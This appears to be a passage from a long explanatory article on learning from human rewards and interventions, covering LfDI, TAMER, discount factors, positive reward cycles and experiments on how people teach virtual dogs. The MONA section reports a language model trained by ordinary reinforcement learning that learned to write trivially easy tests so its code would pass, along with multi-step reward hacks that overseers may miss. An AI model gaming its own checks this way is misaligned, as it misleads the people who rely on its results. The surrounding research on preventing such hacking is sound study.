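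The learner can't observe α, so Zhu and colleagues asked the expert to rate the situation after each takeover on four levels, from a minor mistake (1) to a crash that had already happened or that the expert could no longer prevent (4). People usually know whether they stepped in early or at the last moment, even though they are poor at estimating a delay in seconds.

The program uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. If a supervisor at level 2 took over at the end of one stretch, its total cost was above 2. If a supervisor at level 1 let another stretch pass without taking over, its total cost was below 1, so the first stretch was worse. If the second supervisor was instead at level 3, the program can't tell which stretch was worse, because that supervisor might have tolerated more than the first did. The program learns a cost for each action in each situation from many comparable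 pairs, so that stretches with a higher total are more likely to be the worse ones. The final policy imitates the expert wherever the expert drove and avoids high-cost actions everywhere else. Zhu and colleagues call the method Learning from Delayed Intervention, or LfDI.

The learned cost matters because blaming every step before a takeover doesn't work. When the researchers tried an earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning, and marked all of the last 30 steps as bad, the resulting policies did poorly, presumably because many of those steps were harmless.

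Human experts supervised the car in three simulated driving tasks. The table compares LfDI with HG-DAgger, which learns only by imitating what the expert did. A drive ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Task | Measure | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Average distance | 510 | 928 |
| Highway | Drives that ended early | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout | Drives completed | 61% | 72% |
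| Roundabout | Drives that ended early | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection | Drives completed | 52% | 51% |
| Intersection | Drives that ended early | 45% | 40% |

Better use of late takeovers does not explain all of the large gain on the highway. LfDI also learned from additional drives without a supervisor, in which any crash automatically counted as level 4. Without these drives, 50% of its highway runs ended early. The ratings that experts gave in hindsight also helped. During data collection, Zhu and colleagues gave the experts a target level, which rose as the car improved, to imitate growing trust. When the program used these targets instead of the experts' own ratings, 58% of highway drives ended early. Some takeovers were late because the experts were following these targets, although the researchers also saw plenty of lateness arise naturally. They do not report how many experts took part.

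In a fourth task, a simulated humanoid body was too hard for people to control, so a trained policy served as the expert and took over according to a formula. LfDI had only a small lead here, with an average reward of 3,863 against 3,739 for a method that learned from comparisons, and the standard deviations were above 300. The simulated expert made it possible to vary the delay precisely. With datasets of equal size, HG-DAgger reached 4,165 after early takeovers, 3,714 after average ones and 3,343 after late ones. This is the clearest evidence that lateness itself does harm, although the expert was not a person.

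Two other studies from 2026 suggest that people are less regular than the model assumes. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) studies people who correct a robot's movement by grasping it. Many of the corrections came very late, often so near the goal that they gave the robot little information. Several features of the robot's motion together predicted the timing better than a model based only on how far the motion was from optimal. A cost function that takes the whole situation as input could in principle learn such features, but the formula for the simulated humanoid expert left them out.

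*Q-OIL* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption that the expert acts optimally after taking over, which LfDI makes when it gives those steps a cost of zero. Eight people with experience of remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot arm in three tasks. They tended to step in when the arm's progress had stalled, which a person can notice only after watching for a while. Their action was better than the robot's in just 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

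Researchers could easily put the four-level question to a trainer who gives rewards, asking after each punishment how far things had already gone. The rest of LfDI would be harder to transfer because it uses the expert's own actions, which a trainer who only presses a button doesn't provide. To anchor the learned costs, Zhu and colleagues had to add random errors to the expert's actions and teach the program to assign higher costs to larger errors. Without this step, 99% of highway drives ended early.

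## How far ahead should a learner look when a person gives the reward?

Once a program has matched each signal to the right action, it can either prefer the actions that people praise or plan ahead to collect as much praise as possible. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead it looks. Programmers who write their own reward rules rarely set γ below 0.9, but when people give the reward, much lower values have often worked better. This is because people praise so freely that a learner that looks far ahead can gain more by prolonging a task than by finishing it.

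### TAMER leaves the looking ahead to the trainer

TAMER is based on the assumption that a trainer's feedback already takes an action's later effects into account. Knox and Stone argued that, if so, the learner doesn't have to work out which of many earlier moves deserve credit for a reward at the end of a game. The University of Texas at Austin describes such feedback as "a complete judgement on the long-term desirability of recent behavior".

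This is why TAMER uses γ = 0 and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. When the trainer gives no feedback, the 2009 version does not update its predictions, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Suppose H(s, a) is the feedback that the trainer would give for action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) is the agent's prediction of it. The agent will choose correctly as long as Ĥ ranks the actions in each state in the same order as H, even if the predictions are inaccurate. It also usually doesn't need to try actions at random. If the action with the highest prediction is a bad one, the trainer punishes the agent for taking it until the prediction falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer doesn't know about the best action.

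Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines, while most of the other learning methods in Knox and Stone's comparison had learned almost nothing. Two of those methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. The TAMER agents quickly learned what their trainers knew and then stopped improving, partly because most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game.

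TAMER also relies on the trainer to consider an action's later effects. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) tested TAMER in a simulated ten-by-ten grid, using feedback that gave only a one-step reward. TAMER did poorly, whereas Q-learning, which adds up later rewards itself, learned the task.

Other researchers had also chosen low discount factors, apparently without noticing the pattern. Knox and Stone collected the values, some of them by writing to the researchers. The discount factor was 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie, and 0.9 in two other projects. Another project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of its full value.

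### People praise more than they punish

Thomaz and colleagues found that, on average, 69.8% of the rewards players gave Sophie were positive. In the first quarter of the training, when she was at her worst, 16 of the 18 players already gave more positive rewards than negative ones, so the positive rewards were not a result of her having learned to bake.

Knox and Stone checked two of their own TAMER experiments, in which 27 people taught Tetris and 19 taught Mountain Car, the game with a car between two hills. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive reward even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

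Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may treat the learner as a social being that needs encouragement, and several players said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Or people may give up on punishment because it seems to have no effect, since a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to a single negative reward. If the second explanation is right, people should punish more when punishment works better than praise. The learners in all three experiments had γ = 0.75 or γ = 0, so the trainers had little chance to see what too much praise can do.

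### Why a loop can be worth more than the goal

Suppose a trainer gives the virtual dog from the first section +1 for every step along the path towards the house, including the last one, and ignores any step back. When the dog enters the house, the round ends and so do the rewards. On the last tile before the door, the dog can go in for a final +1. It can also step back for 0, step forward again for +1, and keep doing this for ever. Seen from that tile, the return of going back and forth is

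γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ / (1 − γ²).

| Discount factor γ | Return of going in | Return of going back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.75 |
| 1 | 1 | no upper limit |

When γ is 0.7 or higher, a dog that maximises its return stays outside. The back-and-forth walk is a positive cycle (Knox and Stone's "positive circuit"), a loop of actions that returns to its start with more reward than punishment. This loop earns 0.5 per step on average. Knox and Stone use the same figure in their general calculation, where such a loop is worth about 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 at γ = 0.99.

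The trainer could give a bigger treat at the door, so that reaching it is worth more than going around the loop. That would take a treat of about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 1 no treat would be big enough. The trainer could also punish every step back as strongly as they praise every step forward, so that the rewards around the loop add up to zero, but they would have to do this for every loop the learner might find. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise write that trainers would have to keep their feedback free of "unanticipated exploits". Programmers had already run into such loops in rewards they wrote themselves, but they could rewrite the rule. A trainer who has been praising real progress has no obvious reason to think that the praise is causing the problem.

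### Testing it with people's rewards

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), first looked for such loops in old data. They built a fixed reward model from the feedback of each of the 19 people who had taught Mountain Car, and let new agents learn from each model over 4,000 episodes. An episode was one attempt at the task, ending when the car reached the top of the hill or after 400 steps. They repeated this with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1.

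At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance by the end of learning, with the car using up its 400 steps every time. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents had still learned from the rewards, since with all 19 models they collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. They often drove well for a while and then got worse. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained at γ = 1, and all five were repeating a loop.

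But these trainers had originally taught a myopic learner, and they might have changed their rewards if they had seen the car looping. So in the second experiment, people trained far-sighted learners live. Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps, each lasting 0.8 seconds, and trainers had one key for reward and one for punishment. The researchers randomly assigned each person a learner with one of five discount factors. Training stopped when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

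The learner, which they later named VI-TAMER, predicts feedback in the same way as TAMER but then uses the predictions as one-step rewards. It plans with value iteration, a standard method that recalculates the value of each square from the values of the squares next to it:

V(s) = max over actions a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γ × V(s′)]

where s′ is the square that action a leads to. VI-TAMER went through the whole maze about 40 times per step, so its plans were nearly the best possible for the rewards it predicted. If the robot never reached the water, the fault therefore lay with what it was maximising.

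| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Robot reached the water five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 7 | not given |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

Knox and Stone published the success rates only as a bar chart. The counts in the table are the ones that fit their significance tests, which left out γ = 0.99. The myopic learner did significantly better than the learners with γ = 0.9 and γ = 1, but not significantly better than the one with γ = 0.7. Success drops steeply as γ rises, but the groups were too small to show exactly where the drop begins. The drop agrees with other research, cited in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020), in which people found learners with small discount factors easier to teach.

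Thirty-five of the 42 trainers (83.3%) gave rewards that contained at least one positive cycle. (The overview in Knox and Stone's later article gives 86.6%, which doesn't match the count.) The seven trainers whose rewards had no positive cycle all taught learners with γ = 0.7 or higher, so all ten trainers of the myopic learner created positive cycles, and all ten still succeeded. Positive cycles are common in human feedback, and they do harm only when the learner adds up the rewards.

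### Why did trainers of far-sighted learners punish more?

All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward. At γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, most trainers gave mostly negative reward, so the habit of praising is less fixed than it appeared in the earlier experiments.

Knox and Stone offer two explanations and think both may be true. The first is that trainers adapted, switching to punishment when they noticed that praise wasn't working. One trainer of a learner with γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The second explanation is selection. Trainers who praise a lot fail with a far-sighted learner, so those who succeed with it are mainly people who would have punished a lot anyway.

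Selection can explain why the *successful* trainers at high γ were so negative, but it can't easily explain the same shift among all trainers. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally inclined to praise at the outset. Yet the balance moved towards punishment as γ rose even when Knox and Stone counted everyone, with a rank correlation of −0.54. This is good evidence of adaptation. Among trainers whose robot reached the water at least once the correlation was stronger, at −0.76, as one would expect if selection was also at work. (The groups at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 each lost three of their ten recruits to errors or too little feedback, so there may have been some selection in the full groups as well.)

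Another possible explanation is that the far-sighted robots behaved worse and so gave their trainers more to punish. This may be part of it, but in every group where some robots never reached the water, the trainers of those robots had given a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any trainer whose robot reached it.

Punishment helps because it makes a loop worse the longer it lasts. If every step is punished, the learner's best plan is to reach the water quickly. An engineer could build this in by making all feedback negative, but Knox and Stone reject the idea. The learner would then try to end the task in any way it could, even by falling into a pit, and the trainer could no longer tell it which endings were good.

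### When the task goes on after the goal

A far-sighted learner avoids the goal because the praise stops there, so in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment with one change. When the robot reached the water and reappeared at the start, the learner now treated the move back as one more step in the same task and counted the rewards that followed towards its return. Researchers call such a task "continuing", and a task that ends at the goal "episodic".

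If the dog went straight back to the start after entering the house, repeating the correct path would earn +1 on every step. At γ = 0.99, that is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. Going back and forth in front of the door earns +1 on every second step and is worth about 50, so the dog goes in. Adding the same amount c to every reward in a continuing task adds c / (1 − γ) to the value of every policy. Extra reward from a generous trainer therefore doesn't change which policy is best, provided that the trainer praises good steps more than bad ones. In an episodic task, the extra reward favours the policy whose episodes last longest.

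The robot reached the water five times within 300 steps for 19 of 23 trainers at γ = 0.99, 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9, and 12 of 23 at γ = 1, where the sum of endless rewards has no finite value. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted learner with human reward. No difference between the discount factors was significant at the usual 5% level, so the results show only that looking far ahead no longer did much harm, not that it worked better than γ = 0. Praise was no longer a disadvantage either, and with γ at 0.9 or below, trainers who gave a larger share of positive reward tended to do better.

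Comparing the two maze experiments is risky because they used different people at different times. A myopic learner ignores what happens after the goal, so it should do equally well in both, but its success rate was somewhat lower in the second experiment (not significantly). To avoid this problem in a later experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit close to the start and randomly assigned people to a continuing or an episodic version, both with γ = 0.99. The 15 trainers of the continuing version did significantly better than the 16 trainers of the episodic one on all three measures: whether the robot reached the water ten times, how many trips it completed, and how soon it first arrived.

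### What a myopic learner gives up

A myopic learner is simpler to build and did about as well in the maze, but it learns which steps to take without learning the goal they serve. Knox and Stone tested the effect of this limitation by changing the situation after training. They used only robots that had already reached the water five times within 300 steps.

In the first test, the robots started from each of ten squares that were off the usual route. Of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten within 100 steps, and robots with lower discount factors found it less often. This comparison is flawed because some robots may have visited more of these squares during training than others.

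Next, the researchers blocked the usual route two squares before the water, so that the robots had to find a detour:

| Discount factor γ | Robots that found the detour |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.7 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 of 14 |
| 0.99 | 9 of 19 |
| 1 | 1 of 12 |

A robot with γ = 0.99 can assign a high value to the water itself and plan a new route to it. A myopic robot has stored only the trainer's judgment of each step, and it has no feedback for the steps on the detour. Still, more than half of the robots with γ = 0.99 also failed, perhaps partly because of the feedback they received. Some trainers said they rewarded each correct step and punished each wrong one, which gives a robot no information about where the route leads.

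Knox and Stone also suggest that a far-sighted learner might find better policies than its trainer knows, as the strongest Tetris programs did without a trainer. The maze task couldn't test this because the trainers could see the best route.

Demonstrations may make it easier to benefit from looking ahead. The learner in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) began with a reward function learned from a human demonstration, and it needed fewer steps to learn the best policy as γ rose from 0 to 0.99. A plausible reason is that a demonstration that ends at the goal gives the learner information about the goal before any praise can lead it into a loop.

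### Larger tasks bring the problem back

VI-TAMER could recalculate the value of every square many times per step because there were only 30 squares. This is impossible in a large task, and most algorithms update situations near the agent's current position far more often than distant ones. Knox and Stone built a version of VI-TAMER with this local bias, which planned only along 40-step routes from the robot's current square. In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, the median number of steps before the robot first reached the water rose from 70 to 250.

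They again trace this to trainers' generous praise. All values begin at 0, and praise soon makes the values of the squares around the robot positive, while distant squares, including those near the water, are still at 0. The robot therefore keeps returning to places it knows and never gets near the water, so the trainer has no chance to reward the steps that lead there. An engineer could start all the values high so that the robot would seek out unknown squares. But the robot would then explore for a long time whatever the trainer did, and Knox and Stone expected this to frustrate and confuse people.

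Knox and Stone found a similar result when they reused the old Mountain Car rewards in a continuing version of the task. At γ = 0.99, the car needed about 153 fewer steps per attempt than in the episodic version, a large improvement. But it still did best at γ = 0.7, where it needed only about eight fewer steps than the myopic agent, and that difference was not significant.

The local bias did help in one case, the episodic maze with the pit. More robots reached the water ten times with the bias than with planning across the whole maze, probably because the biased robots were worse at finding the positive cycles. Knox and Stone concluded that engineers should use myopic learning for practical applications and leave far-sighted learning to research until someone solves the problem of local bias.

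### Later systems

According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the central insight of this research is that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. But some recent systems use it as one and do well. In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues turned people's continuous ratings into a reward for each step and added it to the game's own reward. Ten minutes of feedback raised success rates by up to 30% over the same kind of learner without human help. Ji and Chen take this as evidence that using feedback directly as reward can work better in difficult visual tasks.

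The design of the games may explain why positive cycles didn't ruin these results. In the treasure hunt, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for finding the treasure, and a round lasts at most 15 seconds. The bowling game ends after ten rolls. These limits keep loops short, and in the treasure hunt the step penalty also offsets some of the praise. GUIDE therefore shows that human feedback can serve as a one-step reward alongside a programmed reward and a time limit, but not that it could do so alone in an open-ended task.

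Other researchers have returned to γ = 0 for safety. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They were most concerned about hacks that take several steps, because a person may not recognise them as they unfold. Their agent learns to choose each step to maximise the sum of its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later, ignoring the rewards of later steps. As in TAMER, the foresight comes from the person or program that gives the feedback.

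In one test, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write trivially easy tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. Farquhar and colleagues see the main weakness of a myopic learner as partly an advantage, because it has no incentive to learn plans that its overseer doesn't understand, although some of those plans might have been excellent.

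Unlike TAMER, MONA requires the overseer to judge a step by its expected consequences, without waiting to see what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on actual outcomes, hacks over several steps could return even with γ = 0. People who train an agent live usually respond after the action, when they may already have seen some of its results, so a myopic learner trained this way doesn't automatically have the same protection.

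## Are rewards incentives to collect or messages about what is right?

A trainer whose praise sends a learner that plans ahead in loops may have chosen bad incentives, or may never have meant the praise as an incentive. Someone who gives a dog a treat for a step along the path could be thinking "it likes treats, so it will do that again" or "now it knows that this is the way". Ho and colleagues designed their 2019 experiments to find out which of these ideas people teach by, and concluded that people use rewards and punishments as messages. The experiments are strong evidence that people do not set incentives for a learner that plans ahead, but weaker evidence that they send messages, because a learner that repeats whatever has earned it treats would respond to the same feedback in almost the same way as one that reads it as a message.

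### Two learners for the same treats

Ho and colleagues modeled two kinds of learner that a teacher might have in mind, one that treats rewards as incentives to collect and one that treats them as messages about what is right.

The reward-maximising learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect. It is the standard reinforcement learning agent, with the teacher's feedback f in place of the programmer's reward:

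Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max over policies of E[γ fₜ₊₁ + γ² fₜ₊₂ + …]

E stands for the expected value. In each state, this learner takes the action with the highest Q.

The action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about π*, the target policy. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for every policy the teacher might want, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence:

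P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here h is the history of states, actions and feedback so far, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To choose an action in state s, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the policies that would take that action there, and picks the action with the highest total:

chosen action in s = the a that maximises Σ P(π* | h), summed over all π* with π*(s) = a

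The learner also needs an assumption about how teachers give feedback. Ho and colleagues used a pair of S-shaped curves:

P(f | the action is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βf))

P(f | the action is wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(βf))

The number β sets how reliably the learner expects the teacher to reward right actions and punish wrong ones. The experiments used β = 2. Suppose a dog on the start tile thinks that up and right are equally likely to be correct. It goes up and hears "good dog", which counts as +0.5. The two curves give 0.73 and 0.27, so the probability that up is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Another "good dog" for the same step raises it to 0.88. Feedback of 0 has the same value on both curves, so it doesn't change the probability.

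If a teacher praises every step along the path, the action-signalling learner treats the praise as evidence that those steps are right and walks into the house. Going round again would only add to that evidence. The reward-maximising learner can collect more reward by stepping back and forward again, as the last section showed. Ho and colleagues also prove that if some loop yields more reward than the target policy, fixed feedback cannot teach that policy to a reward-maximising learner, because such a learner by definition ends up doing whatever yields the most reward.

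Experimenters can therefore use positive cycles to test whether people treat rewards as incentives or as messages. People who think of the learner as a reward-maximiser should avoid creating these cycles, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, while people who use rewards as messages have no reason to do either.

### Judging one step at a time

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, trained dogs in the nine-tile garden. They judged all 24 possible steps in random order, and a different dog took each one, so nobody could respond to a dog's history. Afterwards, Ho and colleagues asked which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to no feedback at all. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no feedback.

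That sequence matters because of a six-step loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. A teacher who praises right steps and scolds wrong ones would praise the three steps along the path, scold the dog for entering the garden and going further in, and praise it for leaving. Participants' feedback for this loop added up to +1.20 on average.

Ho and colleagues counted people as "knowingly" producing a positive cycle if they rewarded both steps of a back-and-forth walk on the path, or if their feedback for a longer loop matched a sequence they thought a dog would prefer to nothing. Thirty-six of the 39 people met this definition. The researchers also calculated what a reward-maximising dog would do with each person's feedback, and at γ = 0.99 it ended up in a loop for 38 of the 39.

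The evidence does not clearly show that people knowingly give rewards a dog could collect by walking in circles. Participants judged sequences of treats and scoldings, but nobody asked them whether a dog would walk in circles to get treats. A person may believe that dogs love treats and also that they get tired or want to go home. If praise is worth 0.5 and stepping back earns nothing, walking back and forth earns 0.25 per step, so a dog that dislikes each step by more than that has no reason to keep going. Ho and colleagues assumed that their learners had no such motives.

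When the researchers grouped people by their overall pattern of feedback, they found two common styles:

| Step | Signalling right actions (15 people) | Rewarding permitted tiles (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward along the path | Reward | Reward |
| Back along the path | Punishment | Reward |
| From the path into the garden | Punishment | Punishment |
| From the garden onto the path | Reward | Reward |

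The other eight people fell into smaller groups. In their 2015 analysis of this experiment, Ho and colleagues found only one person whose feedback would have suited a reward-maximising learner.

Neither hypothesis had predicted the tile-rewarding style. Misunderstanding the task explains little of it, because 11 of the 16 people who used this style had written beforehand that the dog should go to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or may have expected the dog to think in terms of kinds of tile.

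Tile-rewarders are a problem for the message hypothesis as well. On the tile above the start, they reward both going up and going back down, so an action-signalling learner can't tell which is right. They also create the worst loops, since every step of a walk up and down the path earns a reward. They therefore add to the count of positive cycles without signalling which actions are right. The experiment shows that hardly anyone sets incentives for a far-sighted dog, but only 15 of the 39 clearly did what the message hypothesis predicts.

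Another doubt is that the slider mixed shocks and treats, which are physical, with scolding and praise, which are already a form of communication. People may have used the physical options as incentives and the verbal ones as messages. In Experiment 1b, Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a physical scale (shock, tap, nothing, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a verbal one (harsh scolding, scolding, nothing, praise, strong praise). Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group produced a positive cycle, and the average feedback hardly differed between the groups. People evidently do not reserve physical feedback for incentives and verbal feedback for messages, at least when both are labels on a screen.

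### Do the loops disappear once the dog has learned?

A teacher might reward every step at first and then phase out the rewards, as real trainers often do, so that no loop yields reward by the end. In Experiment 2, Ho and colleagues therefore had people train a single dog over several game days. Participants believed that the dog was responding to them, but it followed a script and improved whatever they did. Near the end of the script, the dog went round the six-step loop.

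| | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 41 |
| Perfect days before the loop | 2 | 7 |
| Average reward for a correct step on the path, on the day of the loop | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Average total for the six-step loop | +0.67 | +0.19 |

Rewards for correct steps on the path shrank but did not disappear. Ho and colleagues reported in 2015 that 24 of the 37 participants still gave the loop a positive total reward after two perfect days. After seven perfect days, the average was +0.19, which was no longer significantly different from zero.

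Ho and colleagues take both results as evidence that rewards are messages. They argue that people trying to remove the incentive could easily have given the loop a net negative reward, and that other loops may still have earned a net positive one. This is fair for 2a, but the result of 2b is more ambiguous, since a teacher who started with generous incentives and slowly withdrew them would produce the same curve. The action-signalling model also doesn't explain why the rewards shrink at all, because a correct step is just as correct on the twelfth day as on the second.

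### Training dogs that exploit the rewards

The scripted dog never learned to exploit anything, so participants had no reason to change their feedback. In Experiment 3, people trained programs that did learn. Ho and colleagues ran the experiment three times, each time with 180 people, 30 for each of six learning programs. Each session lasted ten game days, and a day ended when the learner reached the house or had taken ten steps.

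Four of the learners maximised reward. Two were model-free: they learned the value of each step by trial and error, much as a habit forms. The other two were model-based: they had the map and used it to plan ahead. One learner of each type began with neutral expectations, and the other with high expectations of steps it had not tried.

The other two learners used action signalling with different priors. The uniform prior gave the same probability to every possible policy. Of the eight tiles outside the house, three allow two possible steps, four allow three and one allows four, so there are 2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592 policies. The narrower prior allowed only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile were good, bad or neutral.

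| Experiment | Learner on the screen | Random steps | Rewards for correct steps on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Dog | 20% | Slightly higher for model-based than for model-free learners |
| 3b | Dog | None | Higher for reward-maximising learners on steps closer to the goal |
| 3c | Four-year-old boy | 20% | No detectable difference between learners |

In 3c, the boy had to reach the bathroom by walking on the wooden floor, not the white carpet, and participants could only praise or scold him.

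In all three experiments, people generally taught every kind of learner to stay on the path. They also taught the action-signalling learners to go all the way to the goal, but were much less successful with the reward-maximising learners, which tended to collect rewards on the path instead of going to the goal. The model-based learners, which are better at finding the most rewarding behaviour, did worse on the task than the model-free ones.

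The reward-maximising learners could have learned the task in the time available, so the difficulty lay in the feedback people gave. Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. This teacher succeeded with all six learners. A simulated teacher who rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the two action-signalling learners.

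This answers part of the objection to Experiment 1. Teachers might expect a dog to tire of walking back and forth, but here they could watch it carry on for days, and they still rewarded every step forward.

### Do teachers adapt to the learner?

Ho and colleagues found no evidence that teachers cut the rewards the learner was exploiting. This seems to contradict Knox and Stone's maze experiment, in which trainers of far-sighted learners punished more.

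The two findings are compatible because Ho and colleagues' analysis of adaptation in Experiment 3 covered only feedback for correct steps on the path, whereas Knox and Stone compared the total amounts of reward and punishment. People may well keep praising what is right while scolding the learner harder for turning back. That would fit the view that rewards are messages about what is right, since turning back is wrong however often it happens. It would also fit a teacher who is trying to fix the incentives but hasn't changed them enough.

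Teachers also had little time to work out what was wrong. A session had at most 100 steps, nobody told them how the learner worked, and a dog that kept turning back at the door could be confused, disobedient or greedy for treats. They may have failed to realize that the dog was greedy, rather than realized it and refused to treat it that way. A longer experiment, or one that told people the dog was collecting treats, would separate these explanations. Ho and colleagues also leave open whether some settings could prompt people to adapt and teach by incentives.

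### A running total of treats

The larger problem is that positive cycles trap only learners that look ahead. In 2015, Ho and colleagues pointed out that their two models can differ only if the reward-maximising learner takes future feedback into account. If it ignores future feedback (γ = 0), the formula for Q reduces to Q(s, a) = f.

The similarity goes further than that. Take the action-signalling learner with the uniform prior, and divide the curve for right actions by the curve for wrong ones. The result is e^(βf). Each piece of feedback therefore multiplies the odds in favour of an action by e^(βf), and several pieces together multiply them by e raised to β times their sum. If F(s, a) is the sum of all the feedback so far for action a in state s, then

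P(a is right in s) = e^(βF(s, a)) / Σ e^(βF(s, b)), summed over all actions b in s.

The learner keeps a running total, F, of the treats and scoldings it has received for each action on each tile, and picks the action with the largest F. This is a simpler process than the talk of inferring the teacher's goal suggests.

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) derived the same result for their own version of the learner in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*. They also considered a learner that stores the average feedback for each action where the original stores the sum. Its update is

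new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + (1/n) × [f − Q(s, a)],

where n is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state. This is exactly Q-learning with γ = 0 and a learning rate of 1/n.

The action with the highest total reward usually has the highest average too, but not always. If going left has received +0.4 three times and going right has received +1 once, left has the higher total (1.2 against 1) but right has the higher average (1 against 0.4). Which action the learner prefers in such cases depends on how it stores feedback, not on whether the teacher meant the feedback as a treat or as a message.

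Ho and colleagues infer from positive cycles that teachers use reward to communicate, but they overlook another explanation. A teacher may believe that animals repeat whatever has just brought them something pleasant, which is roughly what the psychologist Edward Thorndike called the law of effect in 1898. This teacher would reward every correct step and create positive cycles everywhere without intending any message. The experiments count against the view that people set incentives for a learner that adds up future rewards, but not against every account of teaching by reinforcement.

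Experiment 3 could have tested this with a seventh, myopic learner that treated feedback as reward. By the equation above, it should have learned from people's feedback about as well as the action-signalling learner with the uniform prior. That was also the learner people taught most successfully in the two dog experiments. It models a teacher's aims the least, since what it learns on one tile doesn't affect its beliefs about another.

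### What happened when people taught myopic learners

Chuang and colleagues did include a myopic reward learner. They recruited 791 people online and analysed the results of 749, each of whom trained three virtual dogs. The garden was a row of four tiles with a door at the right end. The dog started on the tile next to the door, and the teacher had 40 steps to teach it to prefer going right on all four tiles. Whenever the dog went through the door, it returned to its starting tile.

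The screen showed how much the dog currently favoured each step and what it planned to do on each tile. As they moved the slider, half of the groups could also see how that feedback would change the dog's preferences before they sent it.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
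| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Action signalling, sum of feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Action signalling, average feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

The preview made no significant difference to the success rate, though people who had it needed slightly fewer steps when they succeeded. All participants could see the dog's current preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether that display helped.

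Success fell steadily as γ rose, in line with Knox and Stone's results, perhaps because a dog that looks ahead is harder to predict. Surprisingly, action signalling did much worse than Q-learning with γ = 0. The 2021 version of the paper says that this conflicts with the findings of Ho and colleagues, and concludes that teachers expect a myopic learner.

But the last row of the table is also a form of Q-learning with γ = 0. It differs from the first row only in its learning rate, which is 1/n instead of 0.9, and that difference alone almost halves the success rate. The following table shows why, using the example of a dog that has earned three full rewards for going left. The teacher now wants it to go right, which still has a value of 0.

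| Feedback for going left | Sum | Average | Q-learning, γ = 0 and α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rewards of +1 | 3 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Then one punishment of −1 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.80 |
| Then three more punishments | −1 | −0.14 | −1.00 |

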